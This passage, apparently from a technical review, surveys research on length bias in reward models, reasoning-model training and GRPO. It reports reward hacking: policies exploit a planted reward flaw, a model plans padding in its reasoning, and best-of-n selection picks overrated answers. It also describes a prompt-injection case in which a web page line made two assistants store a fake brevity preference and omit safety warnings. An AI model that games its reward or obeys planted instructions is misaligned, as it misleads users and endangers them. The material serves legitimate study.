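The proof shows that a benchmark can fail in this way, not that it usually does. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, another team trained policies with ten reward models of varying quality. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n sampling results and 0.61 with PPO results. A benchmark score is therefore useful evidence about a reward model, but weaker evidence about a particular correction.

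A second theorem describes a sufficient test, which compares answers from policies trained with and without the correction and measures the changes in true quality and in every other known flaw. This theorem is less surprising than the first, because the researchers define the four outcomes by exactly those changes. Their definition is strict, since it counts any change in another flaw as a side effect, even an improvement.

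They recommend testing the correction with best-of-n sampling or a short training run on at least two starting models, while tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, developers can repeat the test with a weaker correction. If quality then improves, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something useful.

The test can miss a flaw if the developer chooses a poor measure of quality or doesn't think to measure that flaw. In the GRPO experiment, for example, a developer who measured quality with MMLU would have concluded that the penalty was harmless.

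Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them. Another twelve reported better results but measured too few possible side effects, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. The corrections may still have worked, but a higher win rate, the usual evidence, can hide a loss elsewhere.

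### A retest of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two corrections on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. The first, from that same paper, removes a direction for verbosity from the reward model's activations. The second, used by Huang and colleagues, subtracts the length trend. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.

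In the comparison by Fein and colleagues, subtracting the trend worked across prompts but not among answers to the same prompt. For each reward model, the table shows the correlations among answers to one prompt before and after this correction. It also shows how often the corrected choice beat the uncorrected one on AlpacaEval, with length controlled, and how often the chosen solution to a mathematics problem was correct.

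| Reward model | Everyday prompts: correlation | Win rate | Mathematics: correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.17 → 0.05 | 50.4% | 0.30 → 0.02 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 48.7% | 0.03 → 0.15 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 50.1% | 0.02 → 0.11 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | 48.2% | −0.01 → 0.13 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
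| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | 51.2% | −0.02 → 0.07 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After the correction, all four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher on everyday prompts and longer solutions higher on mathematics problems. Differences between prompts could explain both results. Suppose that reward rises by 0.5 points per 100 words across all prompts, mostly because questions that get long answers also get high scores, but by only 0.1 points among answers to the same question. Subtracting 0.5 points per 100 words would then leave a penalty of 0.4 points for each extra 100 words among answers to the same question. In mathematics, hard problems may get long solutions with low scores. Reward would then fall with length across problems, and subtracting that trend would add a reward for length.

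The effect on the chosen answers was mostly small. Win rates stayed within two points of even, and the only large loss was the 3.6-point drop in mathematics accuracy for AllenAI's reward model. The researchers also applied the full correction to every reward model without tuning it. The retest therefore doesn't contradict the gains Huang and colleagues found with DPO.

The correction from *One Bias After Another* did better, except that AllenAI's reward model chose worse answers with it. It brought the correlations among answers to the same everyday prompt closer to zero for all five reward models. It estimates verbosity from long and short answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts are less likely to distort the estimate.

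### Shorter text that is harder to read

A model can also shorten its answers by packing more into each sentence, which gives the reader the same content but makes it harder to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined this in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* through a survey of existing models and a separate training experiment.

The survey covered nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and five small open ones. The models held conversations, fixed software bugs and wrote school essays. Clark and colleagues counted features that earlier research had linked to slower or harder reading, including stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and clauses that leave out "that". They also counted verbs that normally need a living subject but were used with things that aren't alive, as in "The whole conversation is eating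 its own tail."

All nine recent models used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and they also used more verbs of this last kind with inanimate subjects. In conversation, most also strung more nouns together and placed grammatically connected words farther apart. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, so the trend can reverse.

To check whether the content required such language, the researchers translated the text into Japanese and back, which kept roughly the same content but put it in more ordinary words. Most of the difficult features became rarer, so the models had used them where simpler alternatives existed. Translation makes most writing plainer, which could explain some of this effect, but the small Llama models' text changed much less. In the Olmo family, word combinations changed least in the base model's text,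 more in the chat model's and most in the reasoning model's.

The survey measured how often the text contained features that tend to make reading harder, not whether people understood it. Its comparisons with human text were also approximate, because it used film subtitles in place of chat. A survey of finished models can't show which part of their training caused the difference.

To test the effect of a length penalty, Clark and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured data about an event into an English sentence. A correct sentence could use either of two constructions, one of which was usually shorter because it left out an optional word. Without a KL penalty, every run with a length penalty ended up omitting an optional "that" almost every time, while people include or omit it depending on the context. The omissions spread to phrases the training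 hadn't covered, such as "sure (that)". With a KL penalty, the preference for shorter constructions grew more slowly.

The habit rarely spread to unrelated constructions. The model shifted toward the shorter form in only one of the four kinds, and only without the KL penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but it doesn't show that the penalty produces noun stacks or odd verbs.

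Clark and colleagues attribute the pressure toward dense prose mainly to verifiable rewards, which depend on whether an answer is correct, regardless of how easy it is to read. They note that human feedback has tended to reward longer output, so their study is not evidence that preference-based fine-tuning makes prose dense. Developers who add a length penalty to preference training should still check the readability of answers as well as their length.

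### What models leave out when a user prefers short answers

The clearest measurements of what short answers lose come from prompting, not training. *Remembered as Brief* keeps the models' weights fixed and changes only the notes in the prompt about what the assistant remembers of the user.

The benchmark has 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three critical items that could change the decision or protect the user. In one, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. Two AI judges checked each answer, and an item counted as missing only if both agreed it was missing.

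The table shows the share of answers that missed at least one critical item. In the second column, the notes include the line "Prefers short, simple answers". The third column uses a stronger cue, in which the notes also describe the user as anxious and the question asks the model to keep it simple. The last two columns show attempts to repair the answers under the stronger cue.

| Model | No preference | Prefers short answers | Stronger cue | With an instruction | Critical points first |
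|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

A one-line instruction to be brief roughly tripled omissions for most models and quadrupled them for Gemini. Between 78% and 96% of the answers that left something out gave no sign of it. Readers can ask for more detail after a short answer, but only if they have some reason to think they need it.

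Across models and several cues, answers for users with a stored preference or trait missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers for users without one. Compared with other answers of the same length, the difference was only 3 points. Very short answers could still include the warning. With the brevity preference, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

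A preference can also come from someone other than the user. When a web page contained a line addressed to AI assistants, Gemini and DeepSeek saved it as the user's own preference for very short answers without warnings. Gemini then left out critical items in 93% of later answers, and DeepSeek in 84%. When asked about the generator, Gemini replied only "Under an eave or awning." GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were unaffected.

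The instruction in the table told the model never to leave out information that could change the decision, and to say when it had omitted details. With this instruction, models flagged nearly all the remaining gaps but restored only part of the missing content. The other method worked better for four of the five models. It had the model list the critical points without seeing the notes about the user's preferences, then write a short answer that had to include those points.

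The benchmark has no human readers, and no subject experts checked its scenarios. When another language model played the user, it made harmful or uninformed plans about equally often in almost every condition, probably because it could already supply many of the missing facts, though people may know fewer of them. Nobody has tested whether a length penalty during training causes the same omissions. Based on the repair, such training might avoid them by rewarding the critical points separately, so that a policy can't raise its reward by dropping them to save words.

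## Reasoning before the answer when the reward is a preference

*Remembered as Brief* found that listing the critical points first helped most models keep them in a short answer. Reasoning models routinely do something similar by writing out their working before the answer. If raters see only the answer, the analysis no longer has to appear in the text they judge.

With z for the reasoning and y for the answer, training aims to maximise

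average of r(x, y) over the pairs (z, y) that the policy writes

The reward depends on the prompt x and the answer y but not on the reasoning z, so reasoning can raise the reward only through its effect on the answer. Training can still shape the reasoning, because the policy generates both the reasoning and the answer. Their joint probability is π(z | x) × π(y | x, z), and rewarding a good answer raises both factors. This sometimes reinforces reasoning that contributed nothing, but over many samples, helpful reasoning should lead to good answers more often than unhelpful reasoning does.

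Moving the analysis into the reasoning makes short answers possible but doesn't reward them, and a preference for long answers still acts on the answer y as strongly as before. The reward also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a careful deduction and a guess with a fabricated justification are indistinguishable to an evaluator that ignores the intermediate steps. They make the point mainly about verifiable rewards, but it holds equally for preferences.

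### Thought Preference Optimization

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, trained a chat model to reason without any examples of good reasoning. Their method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), starts from Llama 3 8B Instruct and repeats these steps for up to four rounds:

1. The model receives 5,000 new instructions, with a prompt to write its thoughts before its answer. It produces eight outputs for each instruction.
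2. A program removes the thoughts, and a judge scores the answers alone.
3. A length penalty adjusts the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest adjusted scores form a preference pair, and each gets its thoughts back.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, thoughts included.

The length penalty compares each answer with the other answers to the same instruction:

adjusted score = N(score) − ρ × N(length)

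N converts a value into the number of standard deviations above the group's average. Suppose one answer's score is 1.2 standard deviations above average and its length is 1.5 above, while another's score is 0.8 above and its length is average. With ρ at 0.5, their adjusted scores are 0.45 and 0.8, so the shorter answer ranks higher. Wu and colleagues choose the smallest ρ at which the preferred answers are, on average, no longer than the rejected ones.

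Comparing answers to the same instruction avoids the errors that arise when a correction mixes easy and hard questions. But the rule for choosing ρ assumes that better answers shouldn't be longer on average, which may be wrong for some instructions.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers trained the same starting model without thoughts, keeping the judge, instructions and penalty unchanged. The table shows each method's best round on two benchmarks, both judged by GPT-4 Turbo. One of them, Arena-Hard, is a set of difficult user requests.

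| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 20.6% |
| Starting model, prompted to think | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| Trained without reasoning | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Trained with TPO | 52.5% | 37.3% |

Prompting the starting model to think before answering made it worse. Training without reasoning accounts for most of the improvement over that model, and training with reasoning, called thought preference optimization (TPO), added about four points. That gain is less consistent on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues tried four combinations of judge, instructions and thinking prompt. TPO's best round beat the best round without reasoning in all four on AlpacaEval but in only two on Arena-Hard.

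They also sorted unseen instructions into 20 categories and had GPT-4 compare the two trained models' answers. TPO did well in marketing, health and translation as well as in mathematics and research. The ranking of categories changed a lot with the judge and the thinking prompt, but mathematics, translation and reasoning were among the categories that consistently improved.

When a program checked the answers, however, the TPO model with the best benchmark scores solved 70.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.2% for the starting model. A version with a looser thinking prompt solved 78.5%. Only 2.2% of the training instructions were mathematical, and the judge did not check solutions against a correct answer.

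Answers were shorter when the model reasoned first. After one round of training, the best-scoring version wrote answers averaging 1,431 characters, compared with 2,787 for the model trained without reasoning. Its thoughts averaged another 1,613 characters. The gap in answer length existed before training, so it came from the thinking prompt. Over four rounds, the thoughts also became shorter, by 30% with one prompt and 61% with the other, although nothing penalised their length.

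A model can also use its reasoning to plan padding. Asked for the smallest breed of dog, a TPO model drafted a two-sentence answer in its thoughts, naming the Chihuahua and giving its weight and height. It then noted that it could add "interesting facts or tidbits to make the response more engaging". The final answer had a heading and a closing line about big personalities. It also said that exceptional Chihuahuas reach "a mere 10 inches", which is taller than the range in the draft.

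### Reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, combined reasoning with ordinary RLHF in a method they call reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). They first fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a plan and then an answer. They then trained the model with GRPO on about 7,500 requests from real users. For each request, the policy generated eight outputs, and a Skywork reward model scored only the answers. They also trained a second copy of each model in the same way, but without the plans.

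The table below shows results averaged over the four models trained this way, two Llama and two Qwen. AI judges scored the first four benchmarks, and programs checked the answers on the others.

| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from real users (WildBench, from −100 to 100) | 35.4 | 41.5 |
| Everyday instructions (AlpacaEval, length-controlled) | 46.2 | 53.9 |
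| Difficult requests (Arena-Hard, style-controlled) | 16.4 | 19.7 |
| Creative writing | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Facts about well-known and obscure subjects (PopQA) | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Precise constraints on the answer (IFBench) | 18.9 | 19.9 |
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU-Redux) | 69.7 | 67.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 50.1 | 48.5 |

Reasoning helped most where a judge compared or graded open-ended answers. The gains were small where programs checked the answers, and scores fell slightly on two of the four benchmarks. Two of the three chat benchmarks correct for length or style, so longer answers alone probably don't explain the improvement on them. But the table shows little evidence that the answers became more accurate.

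Adding verifiable rewards may help with that. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on alternating batches of chat requests and mathematics problems. It solved 24.0% of the MATH-500 problems with reasoning and 21.4% without, compared with 19.4% and 18.8% after training on chat alone. However, the reasoning model scored 13 points lower on AlpacaEval after mixed training than after chat-only training, perhaps because it saw only half as many chat batches.

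Reasoning before answering did not stop answers from getting longer. The next table shows how Llama 3.1 8B's answers to AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts changed during reinforcement learning.

| Change in the average answer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Share ending with an offer to continue | +18 points | +23 points |
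| Share that praise themselves | +11 points | +22 points |

(An answer praises itself if it contains a phrase such as "Here is a comprehensive response".)

The policy could do its analysis in hidden reasoning, but the reward model scored only the visible text, and answers grew as much as they did without reasoning. Answers from the reasoning version had fewer bullet points but more offers to continue and more self-praise.

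In another experiment, the researchers planted a flaw by adding half a standard deviation to the reward of any answer containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the reasoning model's answers contained it, compared with 19% of the other model's. By step 100, both were above 90%. A model that reasons may therefore exploit a flawed reward sooner, although this was a single experiment with an unusually simple flaw.

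People also seemed to prefer the reasoning model's answers. In a blind comparison on 50 WildBench prompts, they ranked its answer above the other version's 62% of the time, though with so few prompts this could be chance. The researchers noticed no significant difference in length between the two versions' answers, so length is unlikely to explain the preference.

### Best-of-n with a length-biased reward

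Extra computation can also go into best-of-n sampling, where a reward model that favours length will tend to pick longer answers.

Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers to a prompt have a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60, and that reward and length follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. The average length of the chosen answer is then

200 + 0.5 × 60 × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chosen answer's reward is m(n) standard deviations above average, and its length rises by half as many standard deviations.

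| Answers sampled (n) | m(n) | Average length of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 tokens |
| 2 | 0.56 | 217 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 243 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 275 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 297 |

With best-of-n sampling, length grows quickly at first and then very slowly. Going from one sample to eight adds 43 tokens, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 22. Training can increase length much more. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the best policy under a KL penalty with β at 0.1 writes answers 300 tokens longer than the starting model's. Best-of-n would need more than 10²¹ samples to match that, because it can only return answers that the starting model has written.

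A correlation of 0.5 is close to what Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023. A newer Skywork reward model showed a correlation of 0.134 on everyday prompts, and at that level picking the best of 100 samples would add only about 20 tokens. Correlations this weak may be one reason correcting reward models for length changed so little in the best-of-n retests. As with training, some of the added length may reflect better content.

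### When more sampling makes answers worse

More samples also give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue that when best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of many answers, it is likely to pick one that the reward model overrates. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

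They illustrate this with a simple formula. Let u be the percentile of an answer's score, from 0 to 1, and let its true quality be proportional to u¹² × (1 − u). Quality then rises with the score up to about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The average quality of the chosen answer is proportional to

n / ((n + 12) × (n + 13))

On a scale where the best possible answer has a quality of 1, this gives:

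| Answers sampled | 1 | 8 | 12 or 13 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the chosen answer | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The reward model's score keeps rising with every extra sample, but quality peaks at 12 or 13 samples. Beyond 156, the chosen answer is worse on average than one picked at random. Length bias could produce a similar curve if moderately long answers are better than short ones but the longest are mostly padding.

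The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, average quality rises steadily as n grows, falls steadily, or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues call this theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows steady improvement. Whether quality falls depends on the reward model's errors among its highest-scoring answers.

To test this, they used 12,600 answers to each prompt, written by a small language model. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, stood in for true quality. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and used these to select answers. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell. In others, the small reward model was so poor that any selection lowered quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on school mathematics problems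 with several reward models, so the pattern also occurs where answers are clearly right or wrong.

One remedy is to select less greedily. Soft best-of-n picks answer i with probability proportional to exp(λ × rewardᵢ), so lowering λ makes lower-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In a simulation where the reward model misjudged only its top 5% of answers, with about 50 or more samples, a well-chosen λ raised expected quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing n or λ needs some true quality scores, which developers would have to get from people or a better reward model.

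### Length bias in models that score reasoning steps

TPO and RLMT leave the reasoning unscored, whereas process reward models score each step of a solution for how likely it is to be correct. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models favour wordy steps. They lengthened steps from mathematical solutions without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite the steps at greater length. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

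Their correction subtracts a penalty for each token. It also uses a second network, trained much like the length head in *ODIN*, to estimate how much of the score comes from a wordy style. In the table below, Llama 3 70B wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the process reward model chose one, judging each solution by its weakest step.

| Correction | MATH-500 accuracy | Length | GSM-Plus accuracy | Length |
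|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Length penalty alone | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Length trend subtracted | 39.0% | 591 | 69.6% | 300 |
| Full correction | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

With the full correction, the model chose solutions that were about 40% shorter and more often correct. When two weaker models wrote the solutions, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, but the chosen solutions were still shorter. Much of the extra length in the uncorrected model's choices was therefore unnecessary. Subtracting the length trend, the approach Huang and colleagues developed for whole answers, lowered accuracy on both benchmarks.

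Scoring the reasoning also lowered performance in chat. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied their reward model to the reasoning and the answer together, the average score across their benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They suggest that a reward model trained on finished answers is poorly calibrated for judging reasoning. Scoring only the answer leaves the reasoning unchecked, but it also keeps the reward model's bias toward length from affecting the reasoning directly.

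### Judges that reason before scoring

The judge can also use computation to reason. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter reward model that writes principles for judging the answers, critiques each answer against them and then gives scores. It can repeat this several times in parallel and combine the results by voting, using another reward model to improve on a plain vote. In comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters, the researchers found that taking more samples could improve performance more than using a larger model.

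Voting reduces random errors but can make a consistent bias worse. Suppose a judge picks the padded version of an answer 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. A majority of nine votes picks it 73% of the time, and a majority of 25 picks it 85%. Repeated judging therefore helps with length bias only if reasoning lowers the single-vote rate to 50% or below.

*Think-J* (2025) trained a judge to reason with fewer than 10,000 examples, and the judge scored 90.5 on RewardBench. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that accurate judges can still be easily biased. In its tests, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to several biases than judges that don't reason, though length bias remained strong across AI judges. The tests compared different models, so differences other than reasoning may also have contributed.

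*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compared ways of prompting the same five open models to judge pairs of answers. The researchers padded one answer in each pair with fluent but redundant text. A chain-of-thought setup called SCoT was the most susceptible to the padding, even compared with the ordinary judging prompt. Another setup, PBP, almost eliminated the effect. Asking a judge to write out its reasoning can increase length bias, perhaps because the padding gives it more material for a justification.

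Studies of recent judges differ on how much length bias remains. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, about a tenth the size of effects reported in 2023. The researchers caution that they used one benchmark and one way of measuring length differences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges clearly preferred answers with added filler, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned toward the shorter version. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five usually chose the complete one, so Claude and GPT-4o weren't simply favouring brevity.

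Training depends on how a judge behaves once a policy is optimising against it. Wu and colleagues used two judges for TPO, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that only outputs a score and a 70-billion-parameter model that reasons before choosing between two answers. The reasoning judge needed a stronger length penalty, and the policies trained with it did worse on both benchmarks. The judges also differed in size and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

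*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reported a more controlled comparison, with results more favourable to reasoning. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher rewards from those judges, but their scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges behaved substantially differently. However, the stronger judge was also a language model, so it could share some of the training judges' biases.

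The problem also occurs in large-scale training. The report on *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, says that the company's generative reward models gave higher scores to longer outputs than to potentially better concise ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Testing and correcting the reward models beforehand often failed to prevent this bias during reinforcement learning. MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to gain reward by producing longer outputs.

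## How long models reason: training rules, penalties and effort settings

Models trained with verifiable rewards usually write longer reasoning as training goes on, even though these rewards depend only on whether the answer is correct. The model may be learning to check its work, but part of the growth can come from the training formula itself. Most of the experiments below measure the combined length of the reasoning and the answer, which in mathematics is mostly reasoning.

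### A length bias in GRPO

GRPO expresses each response's result relative to its group as an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If half the responses are right and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO then divides each response's advantage by the response's length in tokens. The result sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each token.

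| Response | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.005 per token | +0.0005 per token |
| Wrong | −0.005 per token | −0.0005 per token |

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the table also shows how strongly training pushes on the response as a whole. Training discourages a wrong response of 2,000 tokens only a tenth as much as one of 200. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so the bias probably adds the most length there.

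The two effects partly cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, which keeps the bias small. It finds a larger bias in GSPO, a related method that compares the old and new policies' probabilities for whole responses instead of single tokens.

The direct measurements are consistent with a modest effect. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a later one on 100 school mathematics problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 tokens to 295, while right ones stayed at 212. With so few problems, the growth could be due to chance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers separate evidence that wrong responses drive the lengthening. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones.

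Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length. A token in a long wrong response then counts as much as a token in a short one. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, once with ordinary GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses lengthened under both as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter in later tests without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length that GRPO uses in all five of the open-source PPO programs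 they list, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

They also questioned whether longer reasoning shows that a model has learned to reflect. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, already used phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" in its responses. R1-Zero used them more often, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

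### DAPO and the length limit

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes the same part of the formula for a slightly different reason. It reports that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO barely discouraged because it spread the penalty over so many tokens. Models trained with GRPO also learned too little from good long solutions. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight.

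Ordinary GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and the full DAPO method brought the same starting model to 50%. The new division contributed only one point of that gain, raising the score from 41% to 42%, though the researchers report that it also made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

The treatment of responses that hit the length limit mattered more. Training normally cuts these off and penalises them, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Ignoring them raised the score from 30% to 36%. The researchers later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until it reaches 1 at 20,480. A correct response earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through this range, earns 0.5. This penalty raised the score from 38% to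 41%.

The limit can also determine how long reasoning grows. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, compared limits of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The higher limit made the average response nearly twice as long but added little reward. Responses also kept growing on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt, which the researchers call "length inertia". When every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the question, so with a method of this kind, the extra length on easy questions would have to carry over from training on harder ones.

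### When more reasoning helps and when it hurts

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models many times, varying the method and strength of length control within each comparison. Accuracy often rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The best policy with a length penalty solved 24.7% of the problems with about 6,600 tokens per response, while a policy trained without a penalty solved 19.5% with more than 12,000.

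The same pattern appeared in programming tasks and with several kinds of penalty. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, where training without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version, or slightly better.

Policies that reasoned for longer weren't simply worse at finding the right answer. Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and checked whether the most common answer was correct. By this measure, accuracy kept improving with length even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising or begun to fall. Here is how that can happen, with invented figures for two questions that each have only one plausible wrong answer:

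| Policy | Question 1 answered correctly | Question 2 answered correctly | Accuracy of one response | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 100% | 40% | 70% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer reasoning | 70% | 55% | 62.5% | 2 of 2 |

Longer reasoning raises accuracy on the second question above half, so the most common answer becomes correct, but it also introduces errors on the first. The longer policy is better for a developer who samples many responses and takes a vote, while the shorter one is better for a user who sees only one response. Policies with very short reasoning also gave scattered answers, but their most common answer was less often correct. Nohara and colleagues interpret this as the policy stopping before it has settled on an answer.

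Those results compare policies that were trained differently. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, kept each model fixed and varied how long it reasoned. They looked for tasks with inverse scaling, where more reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the prompt states that the user has an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits that makes. The answer is always 2, but the prompt includes up to five irrelevant statements between the two sentences, such as claims about probabilities or fragments of Python code.

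The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In one test, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let each model answer a question five times and ranked the attempts by length.

With probability statements as distractions, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With Python code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers asked for more reasoning. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the probability statements. With the code, it started lower but rose as o3 reasoned for longer.

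DeepSeek R1 had the steepest decline. With five distracting statements, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. But this happened only when the researchers ranked R1's own attempts by length, not when they asked it to reason for longer. An early mistake may make an attempt longer because the model keeps trying to resolve the confusion. The decline in Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that extra reasoning can reduce accuracy, because it appeared in both tests.

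Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini solved more logic puzzles when asked to reason for longer, but when they attempted the same puzzle several times, their longest attempts tended to be less accurate.

In their reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them, which suggests how the distractions worked. Trying to use every detail is sensible when they all matter. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may handle these distractions better.

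Longer reasoning also helps less when the model is missing a fact. A model can work out whether 91 is prime by trying more divisors, but it can't derive an author's date of birth. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve answers to knowledge-heavy questions.

### Penalties that apply only to correct answers

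Length penalties can remove unnecessary reasoning, but a fixed penalty per token can also train a model to stop early on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each token subtracts 0.0001, and a hard problem takes 4,000 tokens of work with a 30% chance of success. The expected reward for attempting the problem is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the model does better by stopping immediately, which earns about zero. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this risk and adds that a single penalty per token is unlikely to suit problems that need very different amounts of work.

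Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid it by applying the penalty only to correct answers:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value z is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average correct response to the same question. The logistic function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.4, the rewards are:

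| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, one standard deviation shorter than average | 0.89 |
| Correct, average length | 0.80 |
| Correct, one standard deviation longer than average | 0.71 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 |

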